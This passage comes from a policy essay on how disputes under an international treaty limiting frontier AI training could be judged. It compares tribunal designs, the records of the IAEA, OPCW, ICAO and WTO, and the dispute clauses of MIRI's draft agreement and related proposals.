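An assembly of this kind would make policy. It might recommend that no developer train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before 2029, and it could consider jobs, medicine, military risks and anything else its members cared about. Its recommendation would apply to everyone in future. A court hearing Kenya's case would have to decide whether one American company had already broken a limit. The judges would have to apply that limit even if most people now thought it was too low.

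*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, or look back at whether institutions acted legitimately. Looking back is closer to judging, but the members would compare an institution's conduct with accepted social norms, which may be much vaguer than a treaty. To turn the review into adjudication, states would have to give the assembly particular parties to judge, legal rules to apply and the power to bind the loser. If the assembly had also written those rules, it would be interpreting its own work.

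An assembly chosen by lot could still help a court. Judges who have to decide how much risk is acceptable may be making policy themselves. They would have less need to do so if the assembly had already proposed a level and governments had put it in a treaty. Without the treaty, the assembly could not bind the United States or China.

### Should the judges depend on the parties?

Governments must decide how much control to keep over a tribunal's judges, and Posner and Yoo think they should keep a great deal. They call a tribunal dependent if the two states appoint its members for a single dispute and can refuse to use them again. They call it independent if its judges have fixed terms and hear cases whether or not the respondent accepts them. In their view, judges are useful because they give both sides neutral information about the facts and the law, and a losing state obeys if doing so would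 harm it less than losing future use of the tribunal. They argue that independent judges are more likely to follow their own ideals or the interests of other countries, which makes the loser more likely to ignore them.

In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) argue that states create independent courts to make their promises credible. A government that promises to limit AI training gains more if others believe it, and they have more reason to believe it if judges outside its control can rule that it has broken its promise. The government may regret accepting such judges when it loses a case, but it still benefits from an agreement that others keep. Helfer and Slaughter call their theory constrained independence because states keep some influence through how they choose judges, the powers they give them and the pressure of professional opinion.

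The ICJ figures seem to support dependence. Posner and Yoo took them from Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams's study of cases between 1947 and 2003.

| How the case reached the court | Disputes | Disputes with a result for compliance | Losers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to send an existing dispute | 15 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Clause in a treaty | 47 | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| General acceptance of jurisdiction | 30 | 10 | 4 (40%) |

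Compliance falls as the respondent has less control over the case. But the 40% figure comes from only ten disputes, so one different result would change it by ten percentage points. Helfer and Slaughter cite Colter Paulson's later study of 14 final judgments since 1987, which found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. It found no link between compliance and whether the states had agreed to send the dispute to the court.

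Missing data are an even bigger problem for the record of arbitration, in which the parties usually choose the judges. Posner and Yoo counted 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989. Their source recorded whether the loser complied in 220 of them, and the loser complied in 206 of those, or 94%. If every loser in the other 247 cases disobeyed, the rate would be only 44%. The true rate is probably between the two.

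Even complete records would not settle the argument, because states choose which disputes to bring. They may agree to arbitrate mainly when they don't mind losing. States that expect to lose in a good court can also settle beforehand. Suppose such a court could hear 100 disputes. States settle 80 in line with the law, and the court decides the 20 hardest, in which half of the losers obey. Its compliance rate is only 50%, although 90 disputes have ended in line with the law. If a weaker court decides all 100 and 80 losers obey, its compliance rate is 80%, but 10 fewer disputes have ended in line with the law. Posner and Yoo acknowledge that such selection effects may make it impossible to prove that either kind of tribunal works better.

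Posner and Yoo also exclude two of the most successful independent courts, the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, because they consider Europe a political community, unlike the wider world. Helfer and Slaughter object that the human rights court then covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. This is a fair objection to treating Europe as a single community, though most of those countries had more in common than the United States and China do.

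Posner and Yoo compare compliance under two systems for settling trade disputes. Under the older one, a losing state could block a ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced that system in 1995, and its appeal court gets the highest possible score on their scale of independence. Losing states complied fully in 54% of 68 cases under the old system between 1980 and 1994, and in 73% of 41 WTO cases, but Posner and Yoo do not consider the difference statistically significant. Helfer and Slaughter point out that the old system's rate since 1948 was only 42%, and suspect Posner and Yoo of choosing the years that suited their argument.

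Posner and Yoo also disagree with Helfer and Slaughter about the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, which the two governments created after the Iranian Revolution. Each government appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal dealt with nearly all of about 3,900 claims and awarded Americans more than $2 billion and Iranians about $1 billion. Posner and Yoo regard this as a success for dependent judges. Helfer and Slaughter reply that a foreign bank was already holding Iranian money to pay the awards, so the method of appointing judges may have had little to do with the tribunal's success. Helfer and Slaughter's explanation seems more convincing, and it suggests that members of an AI treaty could deposit money for compensation before any dispute arose.

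Helfer and Slaughter support independence by listing 15 international courts that the other side left out. All 15 score as independent, and states had kept creating and joining such courts. They also report that, of the 18,277 cases international courts had decided by 2002, 14,946 were decided in the last 13 years of that period. This growth is hard to explain if independent courts do not work. But it was fastest in the two European courts, where private parties can start cases or national judges can refer them, so it is weaker evidence about a court that only governments could use.

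Dependent judges would be of little help to Kenya, because the United States would have to agree to the hearing after it had been accused, and it could refuse. A dependent tribunal might therefore have an excellent compliance rate because nobody could bring such a case. Independent judges could hear it, but the United States might ignore their ruling. Posner and Yoo cite a study of trade disputes by Chad Bown, who found that rulings increased trade more when the complaining country could retaliate effectively. Kenya could do little to retaliate against the United States. The Netherlands would have more influence, even though it has no frontier developer either, because it is home to ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips.

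Under Helfer and Slaughter's theory, the United States would be more likely to obey a ruling in Kenya's favor if China cared about the outcome. If a tribunal found that the United States had broken the treaty's training limit, China would want to know, and the United States might obey the ruling to keep China in the treaty. If the case concerned only damage to a Kenyan hospital, China would have much less reason to care.

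### Agents and trustees

A disagreement about whom judges work for underlies this argument. Alter's *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* describes the usual theory, in which states are principals and judges are their agents. States together create the court, appoint the judges and can rewrite the treaty. On this theory, judges will avoid rulings they expect states to punish.

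Alter argues that judges are better seen as trustees than as agents (*Agents of trustees?*, a working paper later published as *Agents or Trustees?*, 2008). States choose trustees for their personal reputation or professional standards and ask them to use their own best judgement for a beneficiary's good. This makes threats to change the court's powers harder to use and less effective. A government that attacks the judges for being independent is attacking the quality for which it chose them. It has to persuade other governments and lawyers that the ruling is wrong, and the judges can appeal to the same audience.

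If the judges in Kenya's case were agents of the member states, they would worry about their two most powerful principals, since China might also prefer a court that left great powers alone. As trustees they would have more freedom, especially if changing the treaty required the agreement of Kenya and dozens of other members. But if the treaty filled vacancies by consensus, one government could still stop the court from working, as the United States did to the WTO's appeal court by blocking the appointment of new judges.

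Individual judges may be easier to intimidate than the whole court. Dunoff and Pollack (2017) argue in *Judicial Trilemma* that a court can have at most two of three things in full: independent judges, judges who are accountable to states through reappointment, and openness about how each judge voted. If judges sign their opinions and then seek another term, and the United States loses a case to Kenya, it will know which judges to oppose. The court could hide their votes, but outsiders would then find it harder to assess its reasoning. Single, non-renewable terms would protect the judges and still let everyone read their opinions, but states would have no easy way to replace a judge who kept misunderstanding the technology.

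## How have existing international bodies judged what they do not run?

Delegates of other governments judge an accused state at the international agencies for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and civil aviation. The WTO uses independent panels instead, and until 2019 it also had a working appeal court. None of the four runs the reactors, chemical plants, airlines or factories that its disputes concern, so others have to carry out its decisions.

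### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to bombs. Its methods, called safeguards, include accounts of nuclear material, cameras and visits by inspectors. Each country signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Inspectors establish the facts, and the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a country has failed to comply with it.

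Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the outgoing Board gives seats on the next Board to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country in any of eight regions that has none of those ten. The whole membership elects another 22. Each Board member has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority of those voting can find a country in non-compliance.

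The inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, so no state has to file a complaint, as it would in a court. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can later cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and the full membership can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. The Board cannot close a plant or impose a fine. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

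The Statute does not define non-compliance, which leaves the Board wide discretion. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly made small amounts of the kind of material used in bombs. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known, and made no formal finding of non-compliance. Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the agency, defends this discretion in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He argues that a precise definition might let the Board ignore a dangerous case that fell outside it, and that governments sometimes need to delay a finding to make room for diplomacy. In 2009 an international commission argued that the agency should keep to technical criteria and leave politics to the Security Council. Jenkins is probably right that nobody can list every way to cheat in advance. But he concedes that the Board does not explain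 its reasons, so a country that fares worse than South Korea cannot find out exactly why.

A state cannot ask for an independent review if the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, provides for binding arbitration of other disputes. The state and the agency each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. But paragraph 22 excludes disputes about this finding, which the Board makes under paragraph 19. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also demand urgent action from a state even while an arbitration is under way.

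Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, trace the exclusion to the negotiations over the model text. The agency's staff proposed it, and member states agreed that arbitration should not weaken the Board's power to judge non-compliance. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a state with a hidden stockpile could otherwise move it during months of arbitration. But it left the arbitrators only the less serious disputes, and neither the agency nor any state has ever brought them one. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that the agency could use arbitration against a state that keeps obstructing inspectors, but warn that losing would damage the agency's credibility.

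By 2022 the Board had reported six countries to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. Romania and Libya had largely disclosed their own violations, and the Board reported them only for information. Iran has now been through the whole procedure twice.

| Date | Decision of the Board | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Iran has not complied | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
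| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran has not complied | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) list the first two votes country by country. The Board held the other two votes behind closed doors, and MyJoyOnline and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) published the counts that diplomats gave to reporters.

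Both times, the Board found a breach but waited before reporting it. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) says the first delay, of a little over four months, was meant to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy. Iran did not take it, but Russia and China came to support the report. Their support mattered in December 2006, when the Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions.

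In the second case, inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and concluded they came from a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that were not technically credible, so the agency could not tell whether some of the material was still missing. The Board found Iran in non-compliance but put off reporting this to the Security Council. Iran replied the same day that it would build a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined in.

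Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections there when the Board passed another resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The Board reported Iran to the Security Council almost 15 months after the finding. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that the war made inspections impossible. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any penalty (Khaleej Times, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*).

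Sanctions had already returned by a different route. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any remaining party to the deal restore the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to accept the result.

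### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans making, storing or using chemical weapons. Its 41-state Executive Council handles suspected breaches and needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members for most substantive decisions. The most serious cases go to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member state has a vote.

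Article IX of the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

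Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accused of a breach learns of an inspection at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site within 12 hours of their arrival, but it has up to 108 hours after they land to let them in. The inspectors then have 84 hours to work unless the state agrees to more, so the visit can end about eight days after they land. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, switching off computers or opening only a random selection of rooms. A determined government could use these rules to hide something, even though it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. After the inspectors report, the Executive Council decides whether there was a breach, and whether the accuser abused its rights and should pay some of the cost.

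No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. States have also had less confrontational options. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. The OPCW confirmed Britain's result without saying who was responsible. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but no inspection records exist that could prove it.

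Syria is the main case in which the members punished a fellow member. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile for destruction. Reports of attacks continued. In June 2018, over Russia's objections, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A new investigation team concluded in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them.

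Syria did not do so. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Russia could vote against the decision but not veto it. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did Syria little harm, though Syria remained bound by all its duties under the convention, including the duty to admit inspectors. Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, so it seems to have resulted from the change of government rather than the suspension.

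### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in Montreal, sets common standards for air travel under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its member states elect a Council of 36 states every three years. Most of the Council's work is regulation, but Article 84 also gives it the power to decide disputes about the convention. Any state concerned in a dispute can bring it to the Council once negotiations have failed, and states that are parties to the dispute may not vote. The loser can appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal that the other side accepts.

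The convention attaches consequences to some of the Council's decisions, though it does not list the orders the Council can make. Under Article 87, if the Council has finally decided that an airline is breaking the rules, every member must keep that airline out of its airspace. Under Article 88, the full membership must suspend the voting power of a state in default. An appeal usually suspends the Council's decision, but a decision about an airline stays in force during the appeal unless the Council chooses otherwise.

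On 12 May 2025, for the first time in its 80 years, the ICAO Council ruled on who was right in a dispute between states, as ICAO announced that day. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in March 2022 over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Council agreed with the two countries that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) describes the majority as large, but ICAO did not publish a count with its announcement.

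At that stage, Australia and the Netherlands wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparation with them, with deadlines and the Council's help, rather than to award a sum of money. Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Moscow Times (2025) reports two of Russia's grounds: that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, and that investigators disregarded Russian evidence. The first is a serious question of law, which judges are better placed to answer than a council of aviation delegates. But under Article 86, Russia need not act on the decision until the ICJ rules on the appeal, which will be more than 11 years after the crash.

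Earlier cases stalled over whether the Council could hear them. Foysal, in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, counts five ICJ proceedings connected with Council decisions. The court had decided three, all concerning the Council's jurisdiction. Two of those three arose after several neighbours closed their airspace to Qatar's aircraft in 2017 and Qatar complained to the Council. The neighbours argued that the Council had no power to hear a dispute that was really about terrorism and interference in their affairs. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), they appealed on 4 July 2018, so the court took two years to decide this preliminary question. It ruled for Qatar, but the countries made peace in January 2021, before the Council had reached the main dispute. Four countries also complained about Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian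 airliner in 2020, and Iran raised similar objections in an appeal to the ICJ in April 2025 (*Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*).

### Trade

The WTO, in Geneva, has by far the largest caseload of the four. Its members have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995, and its panels, appeal judges and arbitrators have issued more than 350 rulings. Only governments can complain, so a company that loses sales to an unlawful tariff must persuade its government to act. The two sides first negotiate for up to 60 days. Three panellists, usually trade officials, lawyers or academics from other countries, then hear the case.

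A panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it. The losing state can no longer block adoption, because the members adopt a report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which has never happened. The members used to adopt the rulings of the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of seven judges, in the same way.

The WTO usually orders the loser to bring the offending law or practice into line with the rules, within a period that should not normally exceed 15 months. The loser owes nothing for past harm. If it still does not comply, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser challenges the proposed amount, arbitrators set it at the amount of trade the winner is losing because of the breach. This arbitration is the closest any of the four bodies comes to judging whether a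 countermeasure is proportionate. The WTO collects no tariffs, so the winner has to carry out the retaliation itself and pay more for imports.

The World Trade Organization's official timetable allows about a year for a case, or 15 months with an appeal, but large disputes take much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus in October 2004 (case DS316). Arbitrators capped US retaliation at a record $7.5 billion a year in October 2019, 15 years later.

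Winning a case may not be enough to get a settlement. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 about American restrictions on online gambling (DS285) and largely won on appeal in 2005. It asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Because higher tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own shoppers, the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. The members gave their final permission in 2013, but ten years later Antigua had still not used it and the United States had not settled. Kenya, in the earlier example, would be in much the same position if it won a case against the United States.

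The WTO also shows how a single state can stop a court without changing its treaty. American governments of both parties had complained that the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, invented obligations and ignored its 90-day deadline. New judges needed the agreement of every member, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms, leaving one judge on a court that needed three to hear an appeal. Since then, a state that loses before a panel can appeal to a court that is unable to hear the case, and the members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. Governments have done this more than 20 times.

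In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators, using an arbitration clause already in the WTO's rules. More than 50 WTO members now take part, counting each EU country separately, but the United States does not. The first appeal, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen fries (DS591), ended in December 2022 after less than three months. The whole case had taken about three years.

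In December 2022 China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against American restrictions on exports of advanced computer chips, the hardware behind frontier AI. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and China did not request a panel in the next two years. Because the Appellate Body had no members, the United States could have blocked an unfavourable panel report by appealing it.

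### What would carry over to AI

The easiest rule for an AI treaty to copy is that a decision takes effect unless enough states object. Challenge inspections, WTO rulings and the return of the old sanctions on Iran all work this way, and a treaty could apply the same rule to findings of breach. But the rule covered the WTO Appellate Body's rulings and not its appointments, which the United States blocked. An AI treaty would also need a rule for vacancies, such as letting judges stay until someone replaces them.

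Voting rules would be harder to copy, because so few countries have frontier developers. If an AI council reserved seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA's Board does, the United States and China would always be members. If it also barred the parties to a dispute from voting, as ICAO does, the United States could not vote on a third country's complaint against it, but China, its main competitor, could. Independent judges would avoid this conflict of interest, which is a stronger argument for them in AI than in aviation, where dozens of countries have large airlines.

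The interim appeal arrangement would be a poor model for an AI tribunal that lacked either the United States or China. It still covers many disputes without the United States because the EU and its partners trade a great deal with one another. An AI agreement without one of them would leave out a large share of the world's frontier developers, and the remaining members might hesitate to limit their own companies.

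Speed is a bigger obstacle. The MH17 decision took more than three years from the complaint, and the Board took 15 months just to pass its finding on Iran to the Security Council, whereas the training run in the earlier example took 29 days. Inspectors could still investigate a programme that had ended around 2003 because uranium particles remain detectable for decades, but a company can delete its training logs in minutes. Only the challenge inspection, which has time limits measured in hours, comes close to the pace of AI development, and nobody has tried it. The treaty could provide for emergency orders to preserve evidence while a slower case continued.

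Companies own much of what the four bodies deal with, including most airlines and chemical plants, but the bodies mainly judge what governments did. In the Airbus dispute, for example, the WTO ruled on European subsidies rather than on the company. That works when a government's own act is the problem, but a developer might exceed a training limit without its government's help or knowledge. ICAO's rule on airlines is closer to what an AI treaty would need, because the Council judges the airline's conduct and other countries close their airspace to an airline it finds at fault. States could likewise bar a developer that had broken the rules from selling its services in their markets. A ban would put less pressure on a developer than on an international airline, which needs foreign airspace, because the developer could keep training with chips and customers at home. A few courts, including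 the one for deep-sea mining, can hear cases against companies directly.

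## Which designs have been proposed for frontier AI?

Plans for governing frontier AI tend to describe training limits and inspections at length but disputes in only a few paragraphs. Useful points of comparison are who judges disputes, who can bring a case, which rules the judges apply, what they can order, and who carries out the order. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 covers all five, though some very briefly.

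### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would be lower, at 10²³. States would also have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an owner who stayed under the cluster limit would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴.

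The draft's definitions would settle some questions the judges might otherwise have to decide. Article II fixes how to count operations when chips work at different levels of numerical precision. It also presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. A state that complains therefore doesn't have to prove the other side's intent. The problem of proving intent made the American consultants of 1946 give up on inspecting nuclear plants.

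But numbers and definitions can't prevent every dispute. Suppose a company in state B trains three models with 7 × 10²³ operations each, starting the third from the weights of the second. Each run is below the general limit, but the draft also bans post-training runs above 10²³. Under the draft's wording, the third run counts as post-training because it began with an existing model, so it uses seven times the permitted amount. According to the notes accompanying the draft, however, the lower limit is meant for models created before the agreement took effect, which would make the third run lawful. State A would rely on the text and state B on the notes, and somebody would have to choose between them.

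The limits could also change during a dispute. The Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, may lower them immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The lower limits lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. If the Director-General cut the general limit to 5 × 10²³ halfway through one of B's runs, the judges would have to decide whether a run that was lawful when it began had become a breach.

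### From complaint to decision

Article XI's dispute procedure lets any member state complain about an apparent breach, an unclear situation, or another member's alleged misuse of the right to take forceful action against a dangerous project. Companies and individuals cannot start the procedure. A whistleblower can report to the technical body, and retaliation by a government is a violation that the Council can punish.

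Suppose A notifies B of its concern at noon on a Monday, with copies to the Director-General and the Council. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours, by midnight on Tuesday, and explain itself within five days, by noon on Saturday. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. Even five days may be too long, because the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three days, and B's company could finish a run of that size before B had to explain it. According to the notes, the deadline might have to be shorter.

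If A is not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for help in "adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The Council shares the relevant information it holds where it considers this appropriate. It may ask the technical body to collect more documents, hold closed meetings of experts and recommend a solution.

A can also request a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, B has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both A and B must have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model here too, but they reverse its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires every member of the Council to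 agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres.

The Council then decides whether there was a violation. Article XI sets no deadline for this decision, although the whole process is meant to take hours or days. The article also doesn't require a hearing or written reasons, and it provides no appeal. The Council could reject A's complaint without telling A why, which would fall short of full adjudication.

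If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other members take forceful measures. These powers are meant to stop dangerous training. Compensation is not listed, so they offer little to a country after a foreign model has disabled its hospital network.

Article XI does not mention the International Court of Justice, which appears only in the notes. They describe the equivalent article of the Chemical Weapons Convention and add that parties are "encouraged to refer cases" to the court as appropriate. Encouraging parties to use the court does not bind them to accept its jurisdiction, so the final text would need a separate clause to make that compulsory. The notes also suggest that the Council might take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly or to the Security Council,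 where the United States and China each have a veto.

### Two governments as judges

The Executive Council acts only when the United States and China agree, so its fairness depends on who accuses whom. If China or Kenya accuses the United States, the Council can rule against the United States only if the United States votes for that ruling, and Kenya has no vote at all. If the United States accuses Kenya, the accuser is one of the two judges, and Kenya must hope that China blocks the finding. The judges have no direct part in the case only when the complaint is between two other countries, such as Kenya and France. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which fits only the dispute between Kenya and France.

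The Council's other powers make the problem worse. Each of its members can veto decisions of the technical body, so the United States could cancel an order to pause an American training run. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. The Council decides which other states, if any, can join its discussions and see sensitive information. The two governments can also jointly amend the agreement for everybody. A country that dislikes an amendment can leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

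Scher and colleagues defend the choice mainly on political grounds. They argue that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither would join one that went against its security interests. A small Council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. The United States and China would also each use their own intelligence services to check compliance, so neither would have to trust an international agency. The draft cites nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which each side was responsible for checking the other.

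This is a reasonable defence of the arrangement between the two powers themselves. If China caught the United States cheating, it could start its own forbidden training runs, and this threat would probably matter more than anything the Council decided. The Council would then be a useful place to negotiate before the agreement collapsed, but it would not be judging the dispute.

The defence doesn't work for Kenya, which has no training runs to resume. It also conflicts with the paper's view that other countries need to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact limited to the United States and China might hold for only a couple of years before developers in another country caught up. They expect the two powers to bring other countries in through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The lack of an independent judge would give those countries one more reason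 to hesitate.

Barring the accused from voting, as ICAO does, would leave each of the two powers as the other's only judge.

A larger council would solve this, and a related draft has one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its article on disputes is almost identical, with the same deadlines. But its Executive Council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two years, and it decides by majority with no veto. If all 15 voted, eight votes would be enough to find the United States in breach or to send inspectors there. The ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members. If the agency found that a declared training run broke the treaty, it would have to give every member enough information to check the finding.

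The annotations in If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that a stronger central agency requires more trust between governments, and that some may doubt it could stay independent of its most powerful members. They mention starting with only the United States and China as an alternative, and explain that the larger version illustrates what controls might look like if leaders around the world recognised the danger. The two drafts therefore rest on different political assumptions. MIRI's summary of the later version says the Council might even consist of the United States and China permanently.

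In both drafts, the voters are government representatives, as on the IAEA's Board, not independent judges. A compromise would be to let the United States and China keep their veto over changes to the training limits, which most affect their security, and to have a larger or independent panel judge complaints. Both countries would still dislike being judged, but they would have a guarantee that the panel could not rewrite the limits.

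All of this would come late in MIRI's plan. According to the summary, the two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would conclude an agreement only after negotiating limits and testing ways to check them. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

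### Safety institutes that can call a pause

Technical experts could serve as judges instead of diplomats. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier plans in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would give this role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other places. The institutes would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during development. They would have access to the model's inner workings. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

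A developer that crossed the threshold would have to convince the institutes that its model did not pose an unacceptable risk, perhaps with a safety case. Under MIRI's draft, crossing the threshold would itself be a breach. If the institutes decided that the risk was unacceptable, the treaty's members would have to make sure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory, so outsiders would have to test even a project like MAGIC.

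A great advantage of this design is that nobody has to complain before the institutes act. A model comes to them because of its size, even if no foreign government suspects anything. The weak point is the word "network". Some tests need such deep access, and such high security clearance, that an institute may be able to perform them only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would have to accept its results. An American agency would then decide whether American models were safe enough, and a Chinese one would do the same in China. (In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them.)

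In the earlier dispute over a safety case, a developer in country A claimed that its model could not break into a defended network, but an institute in country B saw it succeed with better tools. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, A's institute would have better access to the model than B's, which found the worrying result. The recommendations include no rule for deciding whose view would prevail, no way for B to complain and no way for the developer to appeal. One solution would be a panel drawn from institutes outside the developer's country, but A would then have to let foreign officials examine its most valuable software.

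### Certificates and trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would examine whether each country's regulation of AI met agreed minimum standards, and certify the countries that passed. National regulators would still oversee companies, so the organisation would not need to handle developers' secrets, although it could offer to monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff. The plan covers only civilian AI and leaves military and intelligence systems to separate talks.

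Other countries would enforce the decision through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose production used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. A country might have to put these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual difficulty with sanctions, which is that governments must coordinate to punish an offender and each is tempted to leave it to the others. Because these bans would be automatic, governments would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them.

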